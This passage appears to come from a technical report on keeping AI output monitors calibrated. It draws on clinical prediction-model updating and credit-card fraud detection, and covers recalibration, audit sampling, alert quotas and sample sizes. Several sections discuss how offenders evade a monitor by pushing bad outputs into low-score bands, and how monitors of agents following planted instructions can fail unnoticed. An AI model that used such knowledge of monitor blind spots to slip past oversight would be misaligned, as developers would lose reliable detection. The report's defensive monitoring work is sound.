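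Models that predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also kept ranking patients about equally well while their calibration worsened. Davis and colleagues built the models from patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven modelling methods on veterans' admissions and found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions.

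*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four AI systems that one healthcare organisation used for 18 to 24 months without changing them.

| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
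| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems' AUROCs fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. The imaging system was a partial exception, because its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03. Base rates hardly moved (the share of patients who deteriorated, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%), so the odds correction would have changed very little.

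Kopanitsa also found that calibration tended to be worse, with lower slopes, when more of a system's inputs were missing or late, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. Changes in patients' demographics had no clear association with the slope in any of the four systems. These are correlations from a single organisation, so they don't show that missing inputs caused the problem. For a monitor, the equivalent signals would be truncated prompts or missing tool results, which a developer can count without labels. Such a count would have revealed the cut-off texts in Leong's long-text test.

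### The ladder of updates

Statisticians order the possible updates so that each one re-estimates more of the model than the last. In the table below, *L* is the log-odds of the old score, and *x*₁ to *x*_q are the model's inputs, such as a patient's age. The analyst estimates *a* and the *b* values from new labelled cases.

| Update | New log-odds | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | *a* + *L* | 1 |
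| Intercept and slope | *a* + *b* × *L* | 2 |
| Refit all coefficients | *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*_q*x*_q | *q* + 1 |
| Refit and add *m* new inputs | the same, with *m* more terms | *q* + *m* + 1 |

Changing only the intercept is the same as the earlier odds correction, except that the constant comes from new labels. The analyst chooses *a* so that the corrected scores add up to the number of events in the labelled sample. Changing the slope as well makes all scores more or less extreme. If *b* is positive, neither update changes the order of the cases, so only the refits can improve the AUROC.

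The evasion example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the developer has enough properly weighted audits to know how many bad outputs each band contains after offenders adapt.

| Score band | True probability | Old score | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.1% | 37.5% | 44% | 11% |
| Middle | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Low | 0.061% | 0.010% | 0.013% | 0.063% |

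The old scores add up to 812 bad outputs a day, but the actual number is 1,000. An intercept-only update therefore raises every score, including those in the high band, which were already four times too high. Changing both the intercept, to −1.78, and the slope, to 0.61, brings the scores in all three bands close to the actual rates.

### Choosing an update by closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a procedure called closed testing for choosing among these updates. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, extend it to models with several possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst sets a significance level, such as 5%, and follows these steps:

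1. Compare a refitted model with the original. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with an intercept-only update. If the refit is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with an update of the intercept and slope. If the refit is not significantly better, change those two numbers. If it is, use the refit.

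Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The analyst calculates how probable the new outcomes are under each model, then doubles the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The result is significant if it exceeds a cutoff, which grows with the number of extra values in the refit. Because the procedure stops at the first result that isn't significant, the chance of needlessly updating a correct model stays at about 5%.

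However, closed testing can miss a simple change, such as a shift in the intercept. If the refit has 15 values, the test statistic in step 1 has to exceed 25.0, while a direct test for a change in the intercept would have a cutoff of only 3.8.

Van Calster and colleagues tried their version on a model for pregnancies that doctors can't yet locate by ultrasound. The model was built from only 197 patients, and they updated it with data on 1,422 newer patients at the same hospital and 873 at another. Recalibration greatly improved the model, but closed testing still selected a refit. They recommend refitting all the coefficients only when there are many cases of every outcome. As a compromise, they describe refitting the model with a penalty for moving coefficients away from their recalibrated values.

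### Quarterly updates with 60 deaths

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested the full range of updating strategies on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then simulated updating it in each of the 24 quarters from 2010 to 2015, when mortality averaged 13.2%. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. After each update, they tested the updated model on the next quarter's patients.

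| Strategy | Values re-estimated | AUROC, latest quarter's data | Slope, latest quarter's data | Slope, latest eight quarters' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Refit every quarter | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting on only the latest quarter's data destroyed the model's calibration. The calibration line for its predictions had a slope of 0.02 and an intercept of −1.84. According to that line, about 13% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% died, as did about 14% of those with a predicted risk of 90%. The refit had only four deaths for each value it had to estimate. In seven of the quarters, no patient had one of the risk factors, a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), so the data contained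 no information about its effect.

Intercept-only updates reduced the overall overestimation of risk, moving the calibration intercept from −0.75 without updates to −0.47, but they didn't improve the slope. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival), improved from 0.118 to 0.113. With quarterly refitting it was 0.118, the same as without updates.

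Closed testing did badly for a similar reason. It led to no change in 12 quarters and a recalibration in 7, but to a full refit in the other 5. Each update started from the previous one, so a bad refit stayed in use until a later test rejected it.

Refitting did much better with eight quarters of data, although it never beat the simpler updates. It can work well when data are plentiful. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) refitted the successor to EuroSCORE on 45,016 Dutch operations. On 16,374 Swedish operations, the refitted model had better calibration and discrimination than the original EuroSCORE II.

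The lung-transplant results are somewhat optimistic for every strategy that updated the model, because Schnellinger and colleagues updated it with one-year outcomes as soon as each quarter ended. A real hospital would have had to wait another year to learn those outcomes.

### A model that updates itself

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, built that delay into their design. Their model predicts whether a hospital patient with COVID-19 will survive for 28 days. They trained it on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic in New York and tested it on 25,677 later patients. Survival rose from 77% in the first group to 89% in the second.

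The system checks the latest 2,000 patients each time another 500 arrive. If the average gap between predicted and actual survival exceeds 3 percentage points, it updates the model with those patients. It applies the updated model only to patients who arrive after the 28-day follow-up has ended, because the outcomes aren't known until then.

| Update | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
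| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 |
| Refit with newly chosen inputs | 0.019 | 0.758 |

Changing one number removed more than 80% of the calibration error. Levy and colleagues chose to update both the intercept and the slope, because this needs fewer patients than refitting the model and keeps the same inputs. Updating also affected whether the model was worth using, because over a wide range of treatment thresholds, decisions based on the old model would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better.

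Refitting did no harm here, unlike in the lung-transplant study. A 2,000-patient window contained about 220 deaths on average, and the model used only six inputs, so there were roughly 30 deaths for each value the refit estimated, compared with 4 in the transplant study.

A developer could not copy the trigger unchanged. In the running example, if the base rate rose from 0.1% to 1% and the scores stayed the same, the average gap over all traffic would be only about 0.7 percentage points. The system would never update, even though the high band would have a score of 37.5% and a true rate of 86%. The developer would need a trigger based on flagged outputs alone, or on the ratio of bad outputs found to bad outputs expected.

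### Carrying old evidence forward

Bayesian dynamic updating is a compromise between keeping the old coefficients and discarding them. The analyst treats the previous estimates as evidence and combines them with the new data. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, describe a version in which the starting assumption for the new coefficients is

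a normal distribution with mean = old estimates and variance = old variance ÷ ξ.

The forgetting factor ξ is at most 1, and a lower value gives old evidence less weight. Suppose an input's coefficient was 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and the new data alone give an estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Refitting on the new data would change the coefficient to 0.20. The Bayesian estimate is 0.43 with ξ = 0.9 and 0.40 with ξ = 0.5, because the old evidence is still more precise than the new. Tanner and colleagues carried over only the coefficients and estimated the overall level of risk from new data, so that this level could change quickly.

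This method can follow changes in individual risk factors, which recalibrating only the intercept and slope cannot do. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that some factors, such as surgery on the thoracic aorta, had come to carry less risk than in a fixed model. They recommend either dynamic models or periodic refitting, and note that dynamic updating can change the model smoothly.

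In Tanner and colleagues' simulations, every kind of updating improved calibration when the death rate changed, and quarterly updates worked better than a single update. Bayesian updating did best when a new treatment arrived and there was little new data. When nothing had changed, updating made calibration slightly worse, because each update added random error.

They then tried the methods on the health records of a million people in the UK, to predict who would catch COVID-19 and die of it. They fitted the original model to data from January to April 2020 and updated it every three months. The table gives the calibration intercept for the three months after each update.

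| Predicted period | No update | Intercept only | Refit | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The intercept-only update set the level of risk from a quiet period, and the winter surge that followed brought roughly 24 times as many deaths as the updated model predicted. The original model, fitted to the first wave, was much closer. The refitted and Bayesian models probably did well because they also included recent local case rates, which rise before deaths do. A monitor recalibrated during a quiet month could underestimate risk in the same way when a wave of misuse begins.

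### When acting on a score prevents the event

If doctors treat patients because a model predicts they are at high risk, the treatment will save some of them, and the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model called T-MACS, adds that using a model can also change the mix of patients and the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome.

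Recalibration can do harm when doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of death without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, so 150 of these patients die. An analyst compares the predictions with the outcomes and lowers the score to 15%. Doctors then stop treating similar patients, and 300 of the next 1,000 die. The next update raises the score back to 30%, and the cycle repeats, much like Perdomo and colleagues' example of retraining that never converges.

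In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose constant surveillance, in which analysts compare each prediction with its outcome as soon as the outcome is known. They say the approach needs more research. In the example, surveillance would reveal the gap between 30% and 15% early, but it would not show whether the treatment or a faulty model had caused it.

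Kopanitsa suggests using missing and late inputs as an early warning, because they are visible before doctors respond to a score. Kopanitsa acknowledges that this does not solve the underlying problem, and the outcomes used to check the warning later still depend on treatment. A hospital could measure untreated risk by withholding the score for a random group of patients, but this would be hard to justify if acting on the score saves lives.

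Whether the problem affects a monitor depends on what its score predicts. If auditors review an output that the AI system has already produced, flagging it can't change whether it is bad. But the monitors in Gao's experiments predicted whether an agent was about to follow planted instructions. If a developer stopped the agent after every alarm, nobody would learn which alarms had been right. Unlike a hospital, the developer could let some flagged agents continue in a sandbox, where their actions have no real effects, and label the results.

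### How far the methods apply to AI monitors

The case for updating only one or two numbers is, if anything, stronger for a monitor than for a clinical model. A probe may have thousands of coefficients, compared with 15 in the lung-transplant model, and a developer who uses a prompted language model may have no access to its coefficients. The medical studies also show why a developer should fit each update using only labels that would have been available at the time, then test it on later data.

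The medical evidence for intercept-only updates is less reassuring because it comes from settings where much of the drift moved everyone's risk in the same direction, as better care did for heart patients. Unlike patients, offenders try to manipulate their scores, and in the evasion example an intercept-only update moved the high band's score further from the truth.

Hospitals also learn most outcomes without having to look for them. They record deaths whether a patient's predicted risk was high or low, so their labels cover the whole range of scores, while an AI developer's labels cover only the outputs that auditors read. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay before an outcome was known was shortest for transfers to intensive care (one to three days) and longest for confirmed diagnoses (two to eight weeks).

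Finally, the events in these studies are mostly far more common than bad outputs. One quarter's 456 lung-transplant patients included 60 deaths, enough to update an intercept. At a base rate of 0.1%, auditors would need about 60,000 random audits to find 60 bad outputs, which would take their entire capacity for 30 days. They would need only 160 audits in the high band, so its score is easy to keep up to date. But the slope depends heavily on the low band, where finding 60 bad outputs would take almost 590,000 audits, or five years at the 321 low-band audits a day in the plan described earlier.

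## How does fraud detection keep scores and alert limits usable?

Card fraud resembles AI misuse more closely than illness does. Fraud is rare, fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, and investigators can check only a few suspicious payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, twice the base rate in the running example. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

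The main difference from AI monitoring is that cardholders eventually report much of the fraud that investigators miss. An AI developer can't count on similar reports, because the person who receives a bad output may have asked for it.

### Quick labels and late ones

Fraud labels come from several sources. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the sources available to online shops, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at a card-payment company.

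| Source of label | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator checks an alert | Minutes to hours | Covers only payments that already looked suspicious |
| Customer disputes a payment | Weeks to months | Some customers never notice the fraud |
| Nobody disputes a payment | About a month | Counts unnoticed fraud as genuine |
| System rejects a payment automatically | Almost none | The rejection may be a mistake |

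Fraud labels arrive late, which makes recent fraud look rarer than it is. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and customers report a quarter of the fraud within a week. A bank that treated all other payments from that week as genuine would calculate a fraud rate of 0.05%. If it then applied the odds correction, it would lower a correct score of 50% to 20%.

The bank could instead divide the number of early reports by the share that usually arrives within a week. This works only if customers keep reporting at the same speed. If a new kind of fraud were harder to notice and customers reported only a tenth of it in the first week, the bank would estimate a rate of 0.08% instead of 0.2%.

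Mao and colleagues use labels as they arrive, without waiting to retrain the model. They calculate recent fraud rates, both overall and for particular features of a payment, over a short period and a longer one. The model takes these rates as inputs, so its scores can rise soon after fraud does. In tests on several businesses, this model ranked payments better than one without them. A monitor could take as an input the share of each product's recently audited outputs that were bad, if the developer accounted for how auditors had chosen which outputs to read.

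Ordinary payments change too, often on a regular schedule. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell which of two days a card payment in a Belgian shop came from. The easier the two days were to distinguish, the more customers' behaviour had changed. The 92 days fell into four groups that closely matched working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and school holidays. A developer who compared every Sunday with the previous Friday might find drift every week.

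Giving the fraud classifier each day's group as an input helped only slightly, raising the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, from 0.199 to 0.204. Performance fell in two of the five test weeks. Lucas and colleagues left a week between the training and test data because investigators' labels take about that long to arrive in their setting.

### Correcting for discarded genuine payments

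Fraud analysts often train classifiers on all the fraudulent payments but only a random fraction of the genuine ones. This practice, called undersampling, saves computation and keeps genuine payments from dominating the training data, but it makes the scores far too high.

Suppose payments of a certain kind have a true probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the analyst keeps a fraction β of genuine payments. The odds of fraud among the remaining payments of that kind are *p* ÷ (β(1 − *p*)). A classifier that learns these odds perfectly gives a score *s* for which

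*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *p* ÷ (β(1 − *p*)).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = β*s* ÷ (β*s* − *s* + 1).

This is the earlier odds correction with β as the multiplier. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and others with deriving this form for undersampling.

For example, a public data set of 284,807 card payments contains 492 frauds. Keeping 492 genuine payments to match would make β about 0.00173. A score of 90% would then correspond to a true fraud probability of 1.5%, and a score of 99% to 14.6%. A threshold of 50% would flag payments with a true probability as low as 0.17%, so the analyst has to convert the threshold as well as the scores.

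Like any odds correction, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged. On this data set it reduced the Brier score, so the probabilities became more accurate. Undersampling itself also improved the ranking there. But on a range of other public data sets, models trained on all the data had the best calibration, ahead of corrected undersampled models. Training on all the data has also given significantly better results than undersampling for decisions meant to minimize the cost of card fraud.

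The formula removes only the error caused by discarding genuine payments. As Phelps and colleagues point out, it assumes that the classifier is otherwise right. A common alternative is Platt scaling, which uses labelled data with the natural share of fraud to fit the line

log-odds of fraud = intercept + slope × score.

Modeling the log-odds of fraud as a straight-line function of the score provably can't correct a classifier that learned the undersampled data perfectly. In the example, a line that was right at scores of 50% and 90% would give 2.5% at a score of 99%, when the true figure is 14.6%. If the analyst uses the log-odds of the score instead, a straight line fits exactly, with slope 1 and intercept log β. This is the same line that defines the calibration intercept and slope.

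Ordinary Platt scaling can still work if the classifier's errors push scores towards 50% in a particular way. When an analyst doesn't know how the errors distort the scores, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds of the score. Their simulations used 100,000 or 1,000,000 labelled cases for calibration. Banks can get that many from old payments, but the auditors in the running example would need weeks to label that many.

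Even a well-fitted curve may not minimize losses, because scores that are too low can cause larger losses than scores that are too high. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* notes that existing recalibration methods generally ignore this difference, and defines a version of the problem that accounts for it.

### The alert–feedback loop

Investigators check the payments that a fraud classifier flags, and their findings help train the next classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this the alert–feedback interaction. The investigators' labels are recent but cover only cards that the old classifier flagged. The labels that arrive later cover nearly all payments but may be out of date.

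If a bank simply pooled the two kinds of label, a small number of investigators' findings would be lost among more than a million older labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one classifier on investigators' findings and another on delayed labels, then average their scores:

combined score = 0.5 × feedback score + 0.5 × delayed-label score.

In the main experiment, the delayed labels arrived after seven days. The delayed-label classifier used eight days of payments, and the feedback classifier used 15 days of investigators' findings. Both were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each tree learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments.

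The combined classifier found more fraud among its top alerts than a classifier trained on the pooled labels, in data from both 2013 and 2014–2015. A test of sudden change used ten streams, each joining payments from two separate months. From the first month to the second, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined classifier and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone. Choosing new weights for the combination every day did no better than a simple average.

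The feedback classifier on its own also beat the pooled one at choosing which cards to check, but it had by far the lowest AUROC. It had learned to distinguish fraud from other suspicious payments, and its training data included few ordinary payments. A monitor retrained only on audits of flagged outputs could likewise improve on flagged outputs while getting worse on the rest.

Weighting each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection did not help, because it reduced the influence of the most suspicious payments, which were the most useful for choosing the next alerts. The same kind of weighting did correct the bias when the training payments were a random sample of those above €500. These results concern training a classifier, so they don't undermine using inverse weights to estimate a base rate from random audits.

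The method would be hard to apply to an AI monitor. At the rates in the 2014–2015 data, eight days of delayed labels would contain nearly 3,000 frauds. If the developer in the running example read every flagged output and used the remaining 401 daily audits as a random sample, 15 days of that sample would contain about 18 bad outputs, almost all from the middle band. That may be enough to reveal a problem, but it is far too few to train a second monitor.

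The average of the two scores is not a probability either. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) compared the scores from a similar combined classifier with the actual share of fraud over 15 days.

| Combined score | Share of cards that were fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 0.35% |
| Above 95% | 23.33% |
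| Above 99% | 61.90% |
| All cards | 0.13% |

The undersampling correction would turn a score of 50% into 0.13% if these scores came from a single classifier trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine cards. The actual share of fraudulent cards was almost three times as high. One of the two classifiers learned only from alerts, so no single value of β fits the combined score. A bank that wanted probabilities would have to recalibrate the combined score on labels from its whole range.

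### What exploratory checks cost

Active learning means choosing to label the cases that will improve the classifier most. It often favours cases the classifier is uncertain about. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic for card fraud, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. Each such check also leaves a riskier payment unchecked.

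Carcillo and colleagues tested the idea on 12 million payments over 60 days, again with 100 checks a day. The baseline strategy used all 100 on the riskiest cases. Other strategies set aside five checks for exploration, choosing random payments, uncertain ones or a mixture. Random exploration found significantly less fraud among the top 100 alerts than the baseline, and no form of exploration on its own beat the baseline.

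If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, five random checks a day would find one fraud about every 100 days. Five daily checks of cards with scores near 50% would find one about every 57 days. If these exploratory checks replaced five that each had a 23% chance of finding fraud, exploration would mean missing a little over one fraud a day.

A method that took less work did improve the classifier. Each day, Carcillo and colleagues picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random, labelled them all genuine without looking, and added them to the training data. About two of the 1,000 would have been fraudulent. This raised the share of fraud among the top 100 payments by 5.84%, and a card-level version raised it by 3.21%. Ordinary payments probably helped because the investigators' findings included so few of them. The best results came from labelling about 4,000 payments this way, or about 2% of the day's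 total.

An AI developer could safely use such assumed labels only as training data. In the running example, 1,000 random unflagged outputs contain about 0.4 bad ones before the evasion and 0.9 afterwards. More than 99.9% of the assumed labels would be right in both cases, so they would add little noise. But they would hide the evasion, because every unflagged output would be labeled good.

The study also didn't measure the main benefit of random checks for a monitor, which is finding out what the monitor misses. Carcillo and colleagues judged the strategies by how well they detected fraud over 60 days, not by how well they estimated total fraud. They also cite earlier research in which checking random cases worked better than checking uncertain ones when the change happened far from the classifier's decision boundary. Evasion that moves bad outputs into the low band is a change of this kind.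 A bank can do without random checks because customers will report some of the fraud it misses.

### Releasing some blocked payments at random

When a bank blocks a payment, no customer can dispute it, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Some genuine customers complain, as Mao and colleagues note, but others may shop elsewhere. If the bank labelled every blocked payment as fraud, the next classifier would learn to repeat any mistakes.

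A payment firm can get the missing labels by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and waiting to see which ones customers dispute. It records each payment's chance of release and weights the result by the inverse of that chance, as in random audits.

Suppose a firm blocks 10,000 payments a month, worth $100 each on average, and 80% of them are fraudulent. Releasing 1% of the blocked payments, or 100, would let through about 80 frauds and cost $8,000. The firm could then estimate the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Halving that error would require releasing 400 payments and cost $32,000.

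The firm can reduce the cost by releasing borderline payments more often than almost certainly fraudulent ones. But very small chances of release would make the estimate erratic, as they do in random audits. The firm should also make the random choice once per card instead of once per attempt. Otherwise a fraudster who tried 100 times, with a 1% chance of release each time, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through.

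Most AI monitors don't need random release, because an auditor can read a blocked output without releasing it. When a monitor stops an agent before the agent has done anything wrong, the sandbox tests described earlier are safer than random release.

### Alert quotas when fraud surges

Many fraud systems don't set a probability threshold. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define a day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number investigators can check. This quota keeps the workload constant and needs only a ranking of payments by risk, but it can fail without any visible change in the workload.

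When fraud is rare, an alert quota fills investigators' time with false alarms, and they may begin to ignore alerts. When fraud surges, they find more of it but also miss more. The next table compares a quiet day, using an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, with a hypothetical surge.

| | Quiet day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent cards | 50 | 200 |
| Cards checked | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent cards found | 40 | 80 |
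| Precision | 40% | 80% |
| Precision ÷ highest possible precision | 80% | 80% |
| Share of fraudulent cards found | 80% | 40% |

A manager who watched only precision would think the system had improved. Dividing precision by its highest possible value, as they recommend for comparing systems on old data, makes the two days look equally good. Only the last row shows that the system now misses most of the fraud, and nobody can calculate that row until the late labels arrive. In their data, precision did rise and fall with the amount of fraud. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

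The score of the last case that fits within the quota gives an earlier warning. On a normal day in the running example, the last of the 2,000 audited outputs is in the middle band, where 1.5% are bad. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100, the last audited output is in the high band, where 86% are bad, so most further audits would catch a bad output. Even without recalibration, the last score would rise from 1.5% to 37.5%, and a developer would see that the quota had become too small. The last score would not reveal evasion, because the last audited output would still be in the middle band.

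Surges can also make the labels needed for recalibration less accurate. Mao and colleagues describe fraudsters who find a loophole and place a huge number of orders in a short time, sometimes during the holiday season, when shops are already busy. Reviewers with too many cases make worse decisions. If rushed auditors in the running example missed a fifth of the bad outputs they read, they would measure the high band's probability as 69% instead of 86%. The computer system can also fail under heavy load. A shop's system typically has between 20 milliseconds and one second to decide, and if it takes too long, the payment usually goes through.

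The systems that Mao and colleagues describe can approve a payment, reject it or send it to a reviewer. An AI developer could use a similar policy during a surge by automatically blocking high-scoring outputs that auditors have no time to read. At a base rate of 1 in 100, auditors would leave 4,990 outputs in the high band unread each day. Blocking them all would stop about 4,280 bad outputs and 710 good ones. At the original base rate, the same policy would block more good outputs than bad ones whenever the queue overflowed, because only 37.5% of the band is bad. The developer therefore needs calibrated probabilities to decide when automatic blocking is worthwhile, even if a quota determines what the auditors read.

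## How many audited outputs does each kind of recalibration need?

How precisely a developer can recalibrate a monitor depends on how many bad outputs the auditors find, not on how many outputs they read. Estimating a new intercept with reasonable precision takes at least 100 bad outputs, which means about 100,000 random audits if 1 output in 1,000 is bad. Updates that change more than the intercept usually need more bad outputs. Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate takes far fewer audits because it needs only good outputs.

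### Why finds matter more than audits

Suppose auditors label a random sample of outputs, and the developer uses the labels to estimate a new calibration intercept while holding the slope at 1. The large-sample formula that Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, use is equivalent to

standard error of the intercept = 1 ÷ √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all audited outputs),

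where *p* is the probability that an output is bad. Each term in the sum is smaller than *p*, and the values of *p* add up to the number of bad outputs that auditors should expect to find. The standard error is therefore at best about 1/√(bad outputs found). It is 0.10 with 100 finds and 0.05 with 400.

The limit comes from chance variation in how many bad outputs an audit finds. A sample that should contain 100 bad outputs will typically contain 90 to 110, and a 10% error in the odds is an error of about 0.10 in the log-odds. Good outputs with very low scores add almost no information because their labels were nearly certain beforehand, so 1,000 audits at a base rate of 10% are about as informative as 100,000 audits at a base rate of 0.1%.

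With a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval for the high band's true probability of 37.5% would run from 33% to 42%. Reaching that precision in the running example takes about 130 finds instead of 100, because *p*(1 − *p*) is well below *p* in the high band. Pavlou and colleagues' simulations give similar numbers. When 10% of patients had the event, estimating the intercept with a standard error of 0.10 took 115 events for a model with an AUROC of 0.64 and 146 for one with an AUROC of 0.85.

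The slope followed the opposite pattern, requiring 453 events for the weaker model and only 94 for the stronger one. A model that separates cases well gives them a wide range of scores, and the slope of a line is easier to measure when the points are far apart.

### Clinical rules for checking a model

Medical statisticians also measure sample size in events instead of patients. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew random samples from the records of more than two million British patients, with 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes from 5 to 1,000 events. They tested six published models of heart disease and diabetes risk on these samples and compared the results with those for all the patients. They recommend validating a model on at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

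Even 1,000 events were not enough to show fully how much one of the models, QRISK2 for women, overestimated the highest risks, probably because a random sample contained too few women with such high scores. The same problem arises for a monitor, since only 0.16% of traffic in the running example falls in the high band.

A common rule is to use 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate summary measures such as the calibration slope and the AUROC, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats these numbers only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model's range of scores. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that precise calibration estimates often need more than 200 events.

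Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. About 43% of these patients did. They wanted a 95% interval no wider than 0.3 for the calibration slope, which takes 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. An interval no wider than 0.1 for the AUROC takes only 347 patients.

They then simulated repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated model to see how much its calibration curve would vary by chance. With 949 patients, the curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points for most scores. With 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points, so a developer could easily mistake a well-calibrated model for a miscalibrated one. Narrowing the slope's interval to a width of 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and make the curves only slightly more consistent.

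Calculations like these require the analyst to assume a value for the performance that the study will measure. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) points out that if anyone knew that value, the study would be unnecessary. A developer can repeat the calculation with several plausible values and use the largest sample size that results.

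### From checking a score to updating it

Riley and colleagues' 2024 guidance does not cover updating a model, but its arithmetic also applies to the smallest updates. If a developer measures the intercept with a standard error of 0.10 and uses it to correct the scores, the corrected scores will be too high or too low overall by about that much. The developer would still need a second sample to check the result independently.

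Refitting takes more data. *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) simulated building a model with ten coefficients and an intercept to predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. With data on 456 women, the most reliable fitting method gave a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in 70% of simulations, while random forests never reached that range. Raising the 70% to 90% took about 1,000 women. Because 68% of the women had complications, the scarcer label was "no complication", and a sample of 1,000 would include about 320 women with that label.

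The precision a developer needs depends on the decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no inputs. About 6% of patients get an ulcer within two years.

| Aim | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Sound predictions for the population as a whole | 453 (27 with ulcers) |
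| A narrower interval for a group at 13% risk, if doctors treat above 20% | 1,224 |
| An interval no wider than 10 percentage points for every patient | 9,126 |

The last figure is so high because of the patients with all three warning signs, who make up only 2.1% of the total. Their risk is about 49%, so if doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 6%, a rough estimate for this group is good enough, and 453 patients may suffice.

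A monitor's developer can save audits in the same way. In the earlier example, a band is worth auditing if more than 10% of it is bad. If 37.5% of the high band is bad, 13 audits that found 5 bad outputs would be enough to put the whole 95% interval above 10%. If only 5.7% were bad, as when the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000, it would take about 200 audits to put the whole interval below 10%.

General guidance on sample sizes for updating may come from SS-UPDATE, a project on this subject with Riley as principal investigator. The University of Birmingham lists the project on its page for the Bayesian sample-size paper.

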